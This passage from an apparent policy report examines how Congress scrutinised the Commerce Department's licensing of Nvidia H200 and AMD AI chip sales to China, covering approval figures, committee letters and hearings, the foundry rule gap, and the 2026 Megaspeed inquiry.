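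The documents included a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, more than six months before it became public. It covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the breakdown by seller for the best-known buyers. The last row before the total was calculated by subtraction.

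| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total | Named by the committee as on the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (games and messaging) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance (owner of Douyin) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | No |
| Alibaba (e-commerce and cloud) | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou (short video) | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
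| Baidu (search) | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Other buyers | 307,868 | 0 | 307,868 | No |
| **All** | **579,868** | **300,000** | **879,868** | |

A separate count supports the subtraction. The Washington Post, as quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), put the number of Nvidia chips approved at almost 580,000. That leaves 300,000 for AMD, which matches the total for its four named customers.

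### Did BIS say no to three chips in four?

BIS approved 25.5 percent of the chips that companies asked to sell. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials had been selective. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There was a process in place."

There evidently was one, but the percentage approved is poor evidence that it was strict. Exporters decide how much to request and lose nothing by asking for too much. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced the new policy and almost four weeks before the rule that put it into effect, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Forkast, citing Reuters, reported that after the January rule Nvidia had about 700,000 of the chips in inventory and Chinese orders for more than 2 million. Nvidia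 could have built more, but BIS was approving a quarter of an amount that the companies could not have delivered soon.

BIS also did not necessarily deny the applications for all of the other 2.56 million chips. Some applications may have been pending on 11 May, and BIS may have returned others for more information or approved them for a smaller quantity.

A better comparison for the approved total is the January rule's cap on shipments to China, which Khawam estimates would allow nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents. His measure isn't identical to a count of Nvidia and AMD chips, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that BIS was licensing about as much as its rule permitted.

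The number 75,000 appears seven times in the table's Nvidia and AMD columns. Seven separate judgments about the needs and risks of five companies are very unlikely to all produce the same figure. It looks like a cap on what each seller could sell to each buyer, which Tencent and ByteDance could double by ordering from both sellers. If so, officials were rationing chips by formula, at least for the large buyers. That could be a sensible way to limit the total, but the January rule provided for case-by-case review, and a committee would want to know what was left for officials to review once the formula had set the quantity.

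### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The four companies that the committee identified as being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies received approval for 272,000 chips, or 30.9 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official who specializes in technology competition with China, called it "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. (He described the chips as already shipped to those companies, which the records do not show.)

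The share of approved chips meant for Pentagon-listed companies depends on which edition of the list is used. The committee used the 2026 edition. Inquisitr reports that Bloomberg Law found the Pentagon had added some of the buyers only after BIS approved their licenses, but it doesn't say which ones. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and its 150,000 chips are 17 percent of the total. So, counting only the four companies that the committee named, between 17 and 31 percent of the approved chips were for companies already on the list when BIS approved the sale.

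That is still a lot, and the later additions don't entirely excuse the approvals. The Defense Department helps review license applications and also compiles the list. If it was preparing to list a company as military while BIS was clearing that company to buy advanced chips, the committee could fairly ask whether anyone at Defense objected. But the list mainly limits the Pentagon's own purchasing. It does not prohibit Commerce from licensing a sale, so these approvals may have been unwise but lawful.

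The committee was also worried about some little-known companies on Nvidia's applications. Mast called two of them, Maginfra and New Matrix, suspected "smuggling fronts", and the committee's summary raised similar questions about a third, Aivres Systems. The New York Times had reported that nobody was working in the offices of the first two and that both had ties to sanctioned companies. Yet the committee said the risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the approved buyer, was listed as "low" in every application from Nvidia and AMD. The sellers appear to have assigned these ratings themselves, so the ratings would be weak evidence of what BIS believed.

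Mast said "if" BIS had approved sales to these firms, but Reuters had already reported an approval for Maginfra. Its story of 14 July 2026, cited by Forkast, said the United States had cleared Maginfra and ZTE Kangxun, part of the telecommunications group ZTE, to buy H200s, and a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft to buy AMD chips. The Kingsoft approval can't be in the May summary, because AMD's four named customers account for all of AMD's total. A committee that relied on the May summary in November would have missed at least that license, and perhaps Maginfra's, which it had most reason to worry about.

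### Who decided to publish?

The committee's announcement credits only Mast, saying he "exercised his authorities" under ECRA, and does not mention a vote. That description is odd because section 1761(h) lets a chairman request records but requires the full committee to decide whether to publish confidential ones.

Inquisitr reported, without giving a tally, that committee members voted on 19 November to make the documents public under the provision that allows disclosure when withholding is contrary to the national interest. The report is probably right, because the committee plainly knew which determination the law required, and Meeks, who would have had reason to protest if Mast had bypassed him, instead criticized BIS for approving licenses "with little scrutiny." But a single news report is weak evidence that the committee met a legal requirement. The committee could settle the matter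 by publishing the record of its vote.

Without the vote, the release would have broken the law, though it is hard to see who would have enforced it. Section 1761(h) sets no specific penalty for a committee that publishes without a determination, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over their legislative acts. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that this protection does not extend to press releases, so a company might have been able to sue over the announcement. It would have needed a legal claim and the willingness to sue the people who write its export rules.

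None of the companies or agencies involved seems to have objected publicly to the disclosure itself. Nvidia replied that its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it follows export control law. Commerce pointed to the security requirements in the January rule. A BIS spokesperson came closest to a complaint, telling CNBC that the bureau had given Congress information on denials as well as approvals. This implied that the committee had emphasized only the approvals.

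The companies had reason to complain, because the release revealed to each how many chips the other could sell to named customers. The confidentiality rule exists to protect that kind of information. AMD's shares fell 7.7 percent that day and Nvidia's fell 3.3 percent, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.2 percent. Investors also had other bad news, so the release may explain only part of the fall.

### Records that arrive without a request

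Committees can forget to request licensing records or may not know they exist. Congress tried to fix this in August 2025 with the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which requires Commerce to report yearly to the committees of jurisdiction. For each application to export to a blacklisted organization in a country under a US arms embargo, the report must list the seller, the goods, the buyer, the estimated value and BIS's decision. It must also include the results of any checks on how buyers are using the goods.

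The report required by the 2025 act would have routinely given Congress the 2021 figures on Huawei and SMIC. It would give Congress much less information about H200 sales. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list, which is separate from BIS's blacklists, and the report does not cover buyers that appear only on the Pentagon's list. Commerce could therefore comply fully with the act and still omit most of the sales that Mast disclosed. Congress could close this gap by adding the Pentagon's list to the act's definition of covered buyers, or by requiring a report on all licenses for advanced chips to China.

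The first report was due in August 2026. There has been no clear public sign that Commerce delivered it, but the same confidentiality rules protect the details of each application, so the committees could have received it without anyone else knowing. Mast almost certainly obtained the documents he published another way, since BIS dated its summary three months before the deadline.

### What a license record leaves out

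In its May summary, BIS marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped." Congress and the public have had to piece together what happened next from other sources. Reuters reported in May that there had been no deliveries. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few." Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

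Nvidia's own accounts suggested larger deliveries. On 17 November, two days before the release, it reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China, up from less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the previous quarter. At the price of roughly $27,000 a chip in Forkast's article, that would be about 89,000 chips if all the revenue came from H200s, or some 15 percent of the Nvidia total that BIS had approved by May. The estimate is crude because the revenue includes other products and may include sales under later licenses. Even so, Nvidia's report to investors was a better guide to deliveries than the licensing records.

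Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing any. On 16 November, BIS issued a rule to stop them from leasing Nvidia computing power at data centers in third countries. Those chips sat outside China, so they do not appear in a table of licenses to ship chips there, and neither do smuggled chips. A committee that added up every approved license would get a figure for permitted direct sales, which could be higher or lower than the computing power China gained.

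The reasoning is also missing. Reports on the release describe buyers, quantities and outcomes, but not what the Defense, State and Energy Departments recommended, whether any of them appealed, or who made the final decision. BIS told CNBC that its decisions involve consultation among several agencies, which doesn't establish whether the other agencies agreed. Its statement also seems at odds with the anonymous accounts that Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took control of licensing themselves.

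The committee could request those recommendations under section 1761(h), and it may already have done so even though the release doesn't include them. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, said in a television interview recorded on 3 December, two weeks after the release, that Congress needed to find out what had gone to China and who had approved it.

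## What have letters, hearings and investigative reports changed?

Members of Congress have relied mostly on letters, hearings and published investigations to influence which exports the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves. Both parties produced many of these between January 2023 and October 2026, but the Trump administration still allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China. It did move closer to members' positions on enforcement and on some gaps in the rules, although other pressures could explain much of that change.

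### The 90-day review of BIS

In January 2023 Michael McCaul of Texas, the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to the Commerce Department that it had not properly answered his earlier letters. He argued that BIS had "failed to uphold its legal obligation" to produce documents under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and warned that the committee might use "compulsory process," meaning subpoenas, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Failing to Cooperate With Export Control Oversight, Lawmaker Says* (2023). Later that month he opened a three-month review of the bureau. C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023) reported that some of the requests behind the review were more than two years old and that his staff were considering ideas as drastic as moving BIS to the Pentagon.

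McCaul published the results of his 90-day review on 7 December 2023, more than ten months after he started. He concluded that BIS approved virtually every application to export controlled technology to China and routinely ignored advice from national security agencies. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), he recommended that officials assume any militarily useful item sold to China would reach its military, and therefore deny every license for goods controlled on national security grounds.

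Mayer Brown's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report on 90-Day Review of BIS* (2024) gives the review's figures. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS approved licenses worth more than $23 billion for blacklisted Chinese companies and denied only 8 percent of the applications. Yet McCaul also put licensed exports of controlled goods to China at $1.5 billion for all of 2021, about 1 percent of US exports to China, and argued that stopping them would hardly affect trade.

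The smaller figure covers goods on the control list. The larger one covers licenses for blacklisted companies, which include ordinary products that need a license only because of who is buying them. A license's value is also the maximum that can be shipped under it, not the amount that was shipped. A policy of denial might therefore cost little if it applied only to controlled goods and much more if it applied to everything BIS licenses.

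The review did not bind the administration, and in January 2026 BIS acted contrary to it on AI chips. Some of McCaul's smaller ideas survived. He had asked that BIS specify what a "presumption of denial" includes or that Congress define it in law, and H.R. 8284 would require Commerce to publish the standards. He and two colleagues had also tried to use the bureau's budget as leverage. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked for more money for BIS, they called for stronger controls first, according to WisPolitics' *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls* (2023).

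### The case for selling and the case against

McCaul complained that BIS put business ahead of security. From July 2025, the administration defended chip sales as good for security.

In Khawam's account, David Sacks and other supporters of the sales argue that strict controls helped Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, take customers from American companies. They say selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give Washington some leverage over them. Nvidia and the administration also argue that the revenue pays for American research. The American Bazaar reported that Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, responded to concerns about diversion by distinguishing smuggled chips from those that go "to specifically designated end users" after a security inspection.

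Critics worry most about China's military. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026 that H200 sales were a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" Beijing's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Testimony from the hearing, published by the think tank FDD (2026), compared the sales to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. The comparison is strained because AI chips, unlike submarine propulsion, have a large civilian market, but critics argue that Chinese companies cannot refuse to share civilian technology with the military. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said "we don't have to worry" about military use.

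They also worry about the commercial race in AI. Khawam notes that the January rule's cap would let China buy roughly twice as much computing power as its own factories were expected to produce in 2026. Alibaba's top AI scientist gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of leading the field within five years, and blamed the shortage of computing power. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restrictions, as Nvidia does in sales.

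Much of the disagreement is over how many good chips China can make itself. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, addressed this question in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December 2025 (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He was responding to press reports that White House officials had been impressed by a Huawei system that performed as well as one of Nvidia's best, and by estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" chips in 2026. If those estimates were right, H200s would add little, and refusing to sell them would mostly cost Nvidia money.

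Moolenaar replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's. He thought total computing power, in which China was well behind, mattered far more than the performance of a single server. He also cited an analysis that found parts from Taiwan and South Korea in Huawei's main chip, which made it doubtful that Huawei could produce the chip in large numbers in China.

Chinese companies' orders support his point about supply, since they would hardly have ordered more than 2 million H200s if Huawei could have met their needs. But Beijing restricted those purchases, apparently because officials cared more about building a domestic industry than about relieving the shortage. That counts against the claim that sales keep China dependent. Khawam quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose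 of importing is to catch up better." In 2015, years before the broad American controls, China had also set targets for making its own advanced chipmaking machines. Sales might slow that effort by taking customers from Huawei, but they seem unlikely to end it.

### Where policy moved

The H20 restriction of April 2025 may look like a success for Congress. In February, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Republican Josh Hawley had asked Lutnick for stronger controls. In April, Warren urged him to restrict the H20, according to the committee's list of her letters (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

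On 16 April Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, released a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised American developers that January. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek sent American users' data to China and trained its models on material taken unlawfully from American models. The evidence about chips was weaker. DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have reached it in violation of export controls.

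The government told Nvidia about the H20 license requirement on 9 April, a week before the report came out, so the report cannot have caused it. The senators' letters might have contributed to the requirement, but DeepSeek's R1 model had given officials a separate reason to reconsider which chips China could buy.

The Select Committee also sent Nvidia a letter asking for information by 30 April on customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that products billed to Singapore went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China.

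Nvidia also gave the committee documents about DeepSeek, which Moolenaar described in a letter to Lutnick dated 28 January 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The documents showed that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on the H800, an earlier chip, and had proposed packaging a DeepSeek model for Nvidia's business customers.

The committee said on X that it was "a security failure" when Nvidia technology ended up powering China's military, according to SpaceDaily's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026). Moolenaar was more careful in his letter, acknowledging that when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, it was not on any American blacklist and looked like a civilian laboratory. Part of the evidence was already public, since DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 included the training time that Nvidia's staff boasted about. The documents supported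 his broader point, that a seller cannot predict which Chinese customers will end up serving the military, better than they supported any charge of wrongdoing by Nvidia.

Congress and the administration also moved in the same direction on enforcement funding. In June 2025 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, asked a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee to support a budget of $303 million, which would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS got a 23 percent increase, to about $235 million, judging by figures published a year later by Legis1, a congressional news service. At a hearing on 14 July 2026, Kessler asked for $450 million. He told the committee that penalties for export violations had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but that his agents had more cases than they could handle (Kessler,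 *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

The administration requested this money, so the increase is poor evidence of congressional pressure. Members also dropped the bargain McCaul and his colleagues proposed in 2023, and BIS received its larger budget for the same fiscal year in which it loosened the rules on the H200.

#### The foundry gap

The closest match between members' requests and BIS's actions came in 2026 and concerned a gap that BIS had apparently created by accident. The gap involved two rules from January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule required licenses to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule required companies that manufacture chips for others, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to presume that an advanced chip needed a license unless they had checked the customer. Officials wrote the foundry rule after Huawei used a front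 company to order potentially millions of chips from TSMC.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Warren explained in a letter to Kessler dated 17 July 2026 that the foundry rule had no license requirement of its own and depended on the one in the Diffusion Rule. Without enforcement of that requirement, she wrote, TSMC might again be free to make advanced chips for an unknown company in Singapore or Malaysia that was secretly buying for Huawei (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

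BIS had already dealt with a related problem on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that companies still needed a license to send advanced chips to any business headquartered in China, even at an address outside China. Moolenaar praised the guidance in a statement from the House Select Committee on China, but Warren and Kim, in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, called for Lutnick to testify about why the guidance had taken so long. Congress may have had little to do with the timing. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*, BIS was responding to questions from industry.

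The May guidance left out the foundry rule, and members of both parties noticed. At the July hearing Young Kim, a California Republican, asked about Chinese companies getting chips through foundry subsidiaries overseas, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026). Three days later Warren used her statutory right as ranking member to request licensing records and private BIS letters to companies. She also requested drafts of a June BIS question-and-answer document, because BIS had first posted it under a file name that referred to the foundry rule and later renamed the file. In August the House Select Committee on China (2026) announced that Moolenaar had asked Kessler to make clear that the rule was still in effect and had requested a staff briefing by 31 August.

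On 16 November BIS filed a rule that did much of what they wanted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption and extended license requirements to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule also required licenses for chips in data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Select Committee had described that kind of remote access in an April report, according to MLex's *US House committee warns China maintains pathways to procure AI chips* (2026).

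Pressure from Congress probably helped here. Republicans and Democrats had described the same gap in public, and BIS could close it without reversing a decision by the president. But there are several other explanations:

- Administration officials were themselves worried by June that Chinese companies had used a loophole to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Warren cited.
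- A trade truce with Beijing had suspended another export rule until 9 November, and BIS may have waited for that date to pass.
- Democrats had won both chambers of Congress less than two weeks before BIS filed the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions "predictions of intense congressional oversight" as part of the background.

If the election was what moved BIS, then the prospect of new chairs with subpoenas did more than a summer of letters.

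### Where policy did not move

On 11 July 2025, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Huang before he traveled to China. They urged him not to undermine American export restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025). Three days later, Nvidia announced it would apply to resume H20 sales.

In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, Moolenaar argued that officials were wrong to compare the H20 with the much more powerful chips that American companies could buy, because it was still much better than anything China could make in large numbers (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He asked for a briefing by 8 August on eight subjects, including how many H20s would go to China, who would get them and what had changed since the ban.

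One of Moolenaar's best pieces of evidence came from the administration. When members of the House subcommittee worried in June that China was catching up, Kessler told them that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, though he warned against "a false sense of security," as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported. Five weeks later, Moolenaar used the same number to argue that Huawei could not replace the H20, so withholding that chip would not simply send Nvidia's customers to a Chinese rival.

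Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote on 30 July to ask what "guardrails" would keep H20 chips from the Chinese military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025). The Commerce Department may have briefed her or Moolenaar in private. It did not reverse its decision to allow the sales, and by 27 August some Chinese customers had licenses.

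The same thing happened with the H200. In his December letter, Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision. Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, made a stronger request on 22 December, using their right under ECRA to demand licensing information by 12 January and asking Kessler to brief their committees before he approved any sale (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications." The South China Morning Post reported that they wanted the briefing to cover the chips' military potential and allies' reactions.

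The Bureau of Industry and Security published its H200 rule on 15 January, the day of Moolenaar's deadline and three days after the Democrats' deadline. Congress eventually got licensing data. However, the summary that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November was dated 11 May, and it is unclear whose request it answered.

Critics in Congress may have influenced the rule's safeguards, such as the limit on total shipments and the independent testing. Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms, according to Khawam. But an administration allowing sales of advanced chips to a rival would have wanted some conditions anyway, if only to defend the decision.

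Members did at least learn about the sales from hearings. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told House Foreign Affairs that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler left the H200 out of his prepared statement, but he said during the hearing that a few had shipped, as The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reported. This was the first official confirmation of shipments.

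#### Chipmaking equipment

The Select Committee's most thorough investigation was about the machines that make chips. For 11 months its staff collected information from five companies that supply 80 to 85 percent of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. All five cooperated. The staff showed each company the findings about it and incorporated some of its comments. The companies' data, which the committee assumed were accurate, cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025.

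The House Select Committee on China's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025, contains these findings:

- Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of the companies' total revenue.
- State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the companies' Chinese revenue in 2024.
- At four of the five companies, 45 percent of combined Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from buyers that are now under US restrictions.

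The last figure includes sales made before the United States restricted the buyers, so it does not show that the companies ignored controls. The committee did not look for illegal conduct and alleged none. The controls may have caused some of the growth in sales, because Chinese companies had a reason to stockpile machines before the rules tightened further.

The committee mainly concluded that restricting individual buyers does not work well when other Chinese companies can buy the same machines. It recommended China-wide bans on a wider range of equipment, similar rules in the Netherlands and Japan, and automatic restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted chipmakers. A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking equipment on 20 November. McGuire (2025), a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified in *Protecting the Foundation* that these controls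 were among the strongest tools the United States had.

By then BIS had instead loosened its restrictions on affiliates. On 12 November it suspended for a year its rule extending restrictions to companies partly owned by blacklisted ones, under the truce that President Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan. At the July 2026 hearing, Young Kim was still asking about progress in getting allies to match American controls on equipment.

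The truce may also explain why BIS stopped adding companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. In a 29 July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that BIS had added no company since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. She cited a Reuters report that officials had held off adding more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Members of both parties had criticized the freeze at Kessler's hearing two weeks earlier. By the end of October, there was no clear sign that BIS had resumed adding companies.

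In these cases, members were asking the administration to take back a promise it had made to Beijing or Nvidia. Letters had a better chance of getting the foundry gap closed, probably because that required no such reversal.

### Why a letter can go unanswered

A letter from a member of Congress is a request, and the writer chooses its deadline. No general law punishes an official who ignores such a letter. Warren and Meeks had a better claim than most because ECRA entitles them to the records, but the act sets no penalty for withholding them.

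A committee can force an answer only by issuing a subpoena, which normally requires the support of its majority. McCaul could threaten one in January 2023 because his party had just taken control of the House. Warren and Meeks could not, and the Republican chairs who could were writing to an administration of their own party. Moolenaar argued in the December letter to Lutnick that the H200 decision was a mistake, but he also wrote that he was "fully committed to advancing President Trump's vision," so an official reading the letter would have had little reason to expect a subpoena.

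Some letters are also easy to deflect. In her letter of 29 July, Warren wrote that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, but also asked why there had been only four in 2026. She seems to have confused additions with the four regulatory notices BIS had published that year. Her other questions were good, such as why the average license took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself. But a department that did not want to answer them could correct the mistake and say little else.

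In the same letter, Warren asked for the 2024 annual report that ECRA requires. If she asked because Commerce had never delivered it, then even a legally required report can be long overdue without consequences.

### What letters are still good for

Members can later use officials' statements to Congress against them. Moolenaar began his H20 letter with Lutnick's statement at his confirmation hearing that China must be stopped from "using our tools to compete with us." Warren quoted the promise Kessler made during his confirmation to use the tools Congress had given BIS. In July 2026, Senate Banking questioned a BIS nominee about chip sales to China. She said her approach was to "go back to the statute," according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026). Members can quote that answer if she approves a sale they think violates ECRA's policy statement.

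Letters also put officials on notice. Warren and Meeks warned Kessler about military use of the H200 in December, before BIS published its rule, so he cannot easily claim he was not warned. Moolenaar gave Lutnick a similar warning in January, about two weeks after the rule came out.

Companies often respond more fully than the government does. The five equipment makers gave the Select Committee sales data for more than three years, and Nvidia handed over internal records about DeepSeek. Companies have reason to cooperate because Congress could pass a law that would harm them far more than spending a few months answering questions. They can also learn from letters which rules may tighten. A chipmaker that saw both parties asking about the foundry gap in the summer of 2026 had good reason to check its customers more carefully, regardless of what BIS was enforcing at the time.

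Finally, members use letters and reports to develop ideas for bills. In his July 2025 letter, Moolenaar suggested that Commerce allow only chips slightly better than what China could make itself. The next month he made this a formal proposal and added a second limit, which would keep China's total AI computing power at or below 10 percent of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. By spring 2026 he had a bill, the SCALE Act, which would tie export controls to objective measures of chip performance, according to the committee's announcement.

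The H200 decision led to a bill much faster. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). His committee heard Pottinger's testimony on 14 January and approved the bill a week later.

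## Can Congress compel officials and companies to explain themselves?

Congress can force a company such as Nvidia to produce witnesses and records, because a company that defies a subpoena can be taken to court. It can also subpoena a cabinet secretary, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who refuse to comply, and its policy is not to prosecute officials whose refusal is based on the president's claim of executive privilege. In November and December 2026, committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia about a customer, the Singapore data center company Megaspeed. By 8 December they had obtained a good deal of testimony, apparently without serving any subpoenas.

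### How the Megaspeed inquiry began

Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Federal investigators suspected the company of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

In the autumn of 2026, newspapers reported that US officials suspected a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of working with Chinese intelligence, and that she had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026), Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship but told House members he did not believe she was a spy. The New York Times then reported that the Commerce Department had halted its own investigation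 of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, which gave the committees a question about export controls as well as espionage.

Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed in Singapore and Malaysia probably needed no license, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not extend its chip license requirement to those countries until 16 November 2026. Without an application, BIS would have had no licensing file to give a congressional committee, so members had to question the people involved.

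### Requests and interviews

A committee usually starts with a voluntary request. In early November the chairmen of House Foreign Affairs, House Intelligence and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party invited Huang to a joint closed briefing. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, said on 12 November that the chairmen would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date. That evening they invited Huang to a transcribed interview on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to one on 2 December, and both men attended.

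Huang resigned as chief executive on the day of that second request. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, already calls him the "former" head of Nvidia. The company reinstated him on 23 November, so he testified in December as chief executive.

The change from a briefing to a transcribed interview mattered because a transcribed interview produces a verbatim record, while members leave a briefing with their notes. Witnesses attend transcribed interviews voluntarily, usually with lawyers, and can decline to answer. Committees often don't put them under oath, though they do in depositions, which they can compel by subpoena.

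Even a witness who is not under oath commits a federal crime by knowingly giving a committee a materially false statement in an authorized investigation, and can face up to five years in prison. Prosecuting a witness for claiming not to remember is much harder. Huang answered questions for close to 12 hours on 1 December and said repeatedly that he didn't know or couldn't remember, according to Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026). Mast called Huang's testimony "unbelievable" and Teter's "beyond forthright."

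Requests to officials produced less. Mast invited Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, to a committee hearing on 3 December. There is no public sign that Kessler appeared, and on 8 December *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) described members as still having questions for him. It also quoted a former BIS official who thought a subpoena would help establish who had decided not to blacklist Megaspeed sooner. Mast does not seem to have subpoenaed the official he blamed most, although he had publicly threatened Huang with a subpoena through his fellow chairman.

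Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also asked for briefings by 2 December. The committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce* includes his letters to Kessler, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia in Huang's absence.

### Keeping the records safe

Lawmakers can ask officials and companies to preserve documents before they have the power to compel anyone to hand them over. Warren and Coons did this on 11 November in a letter to Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Stephen Miller at the White House. Democrats had won both chambers eight days earlier, but the two senators would not control a committee for almost two months.

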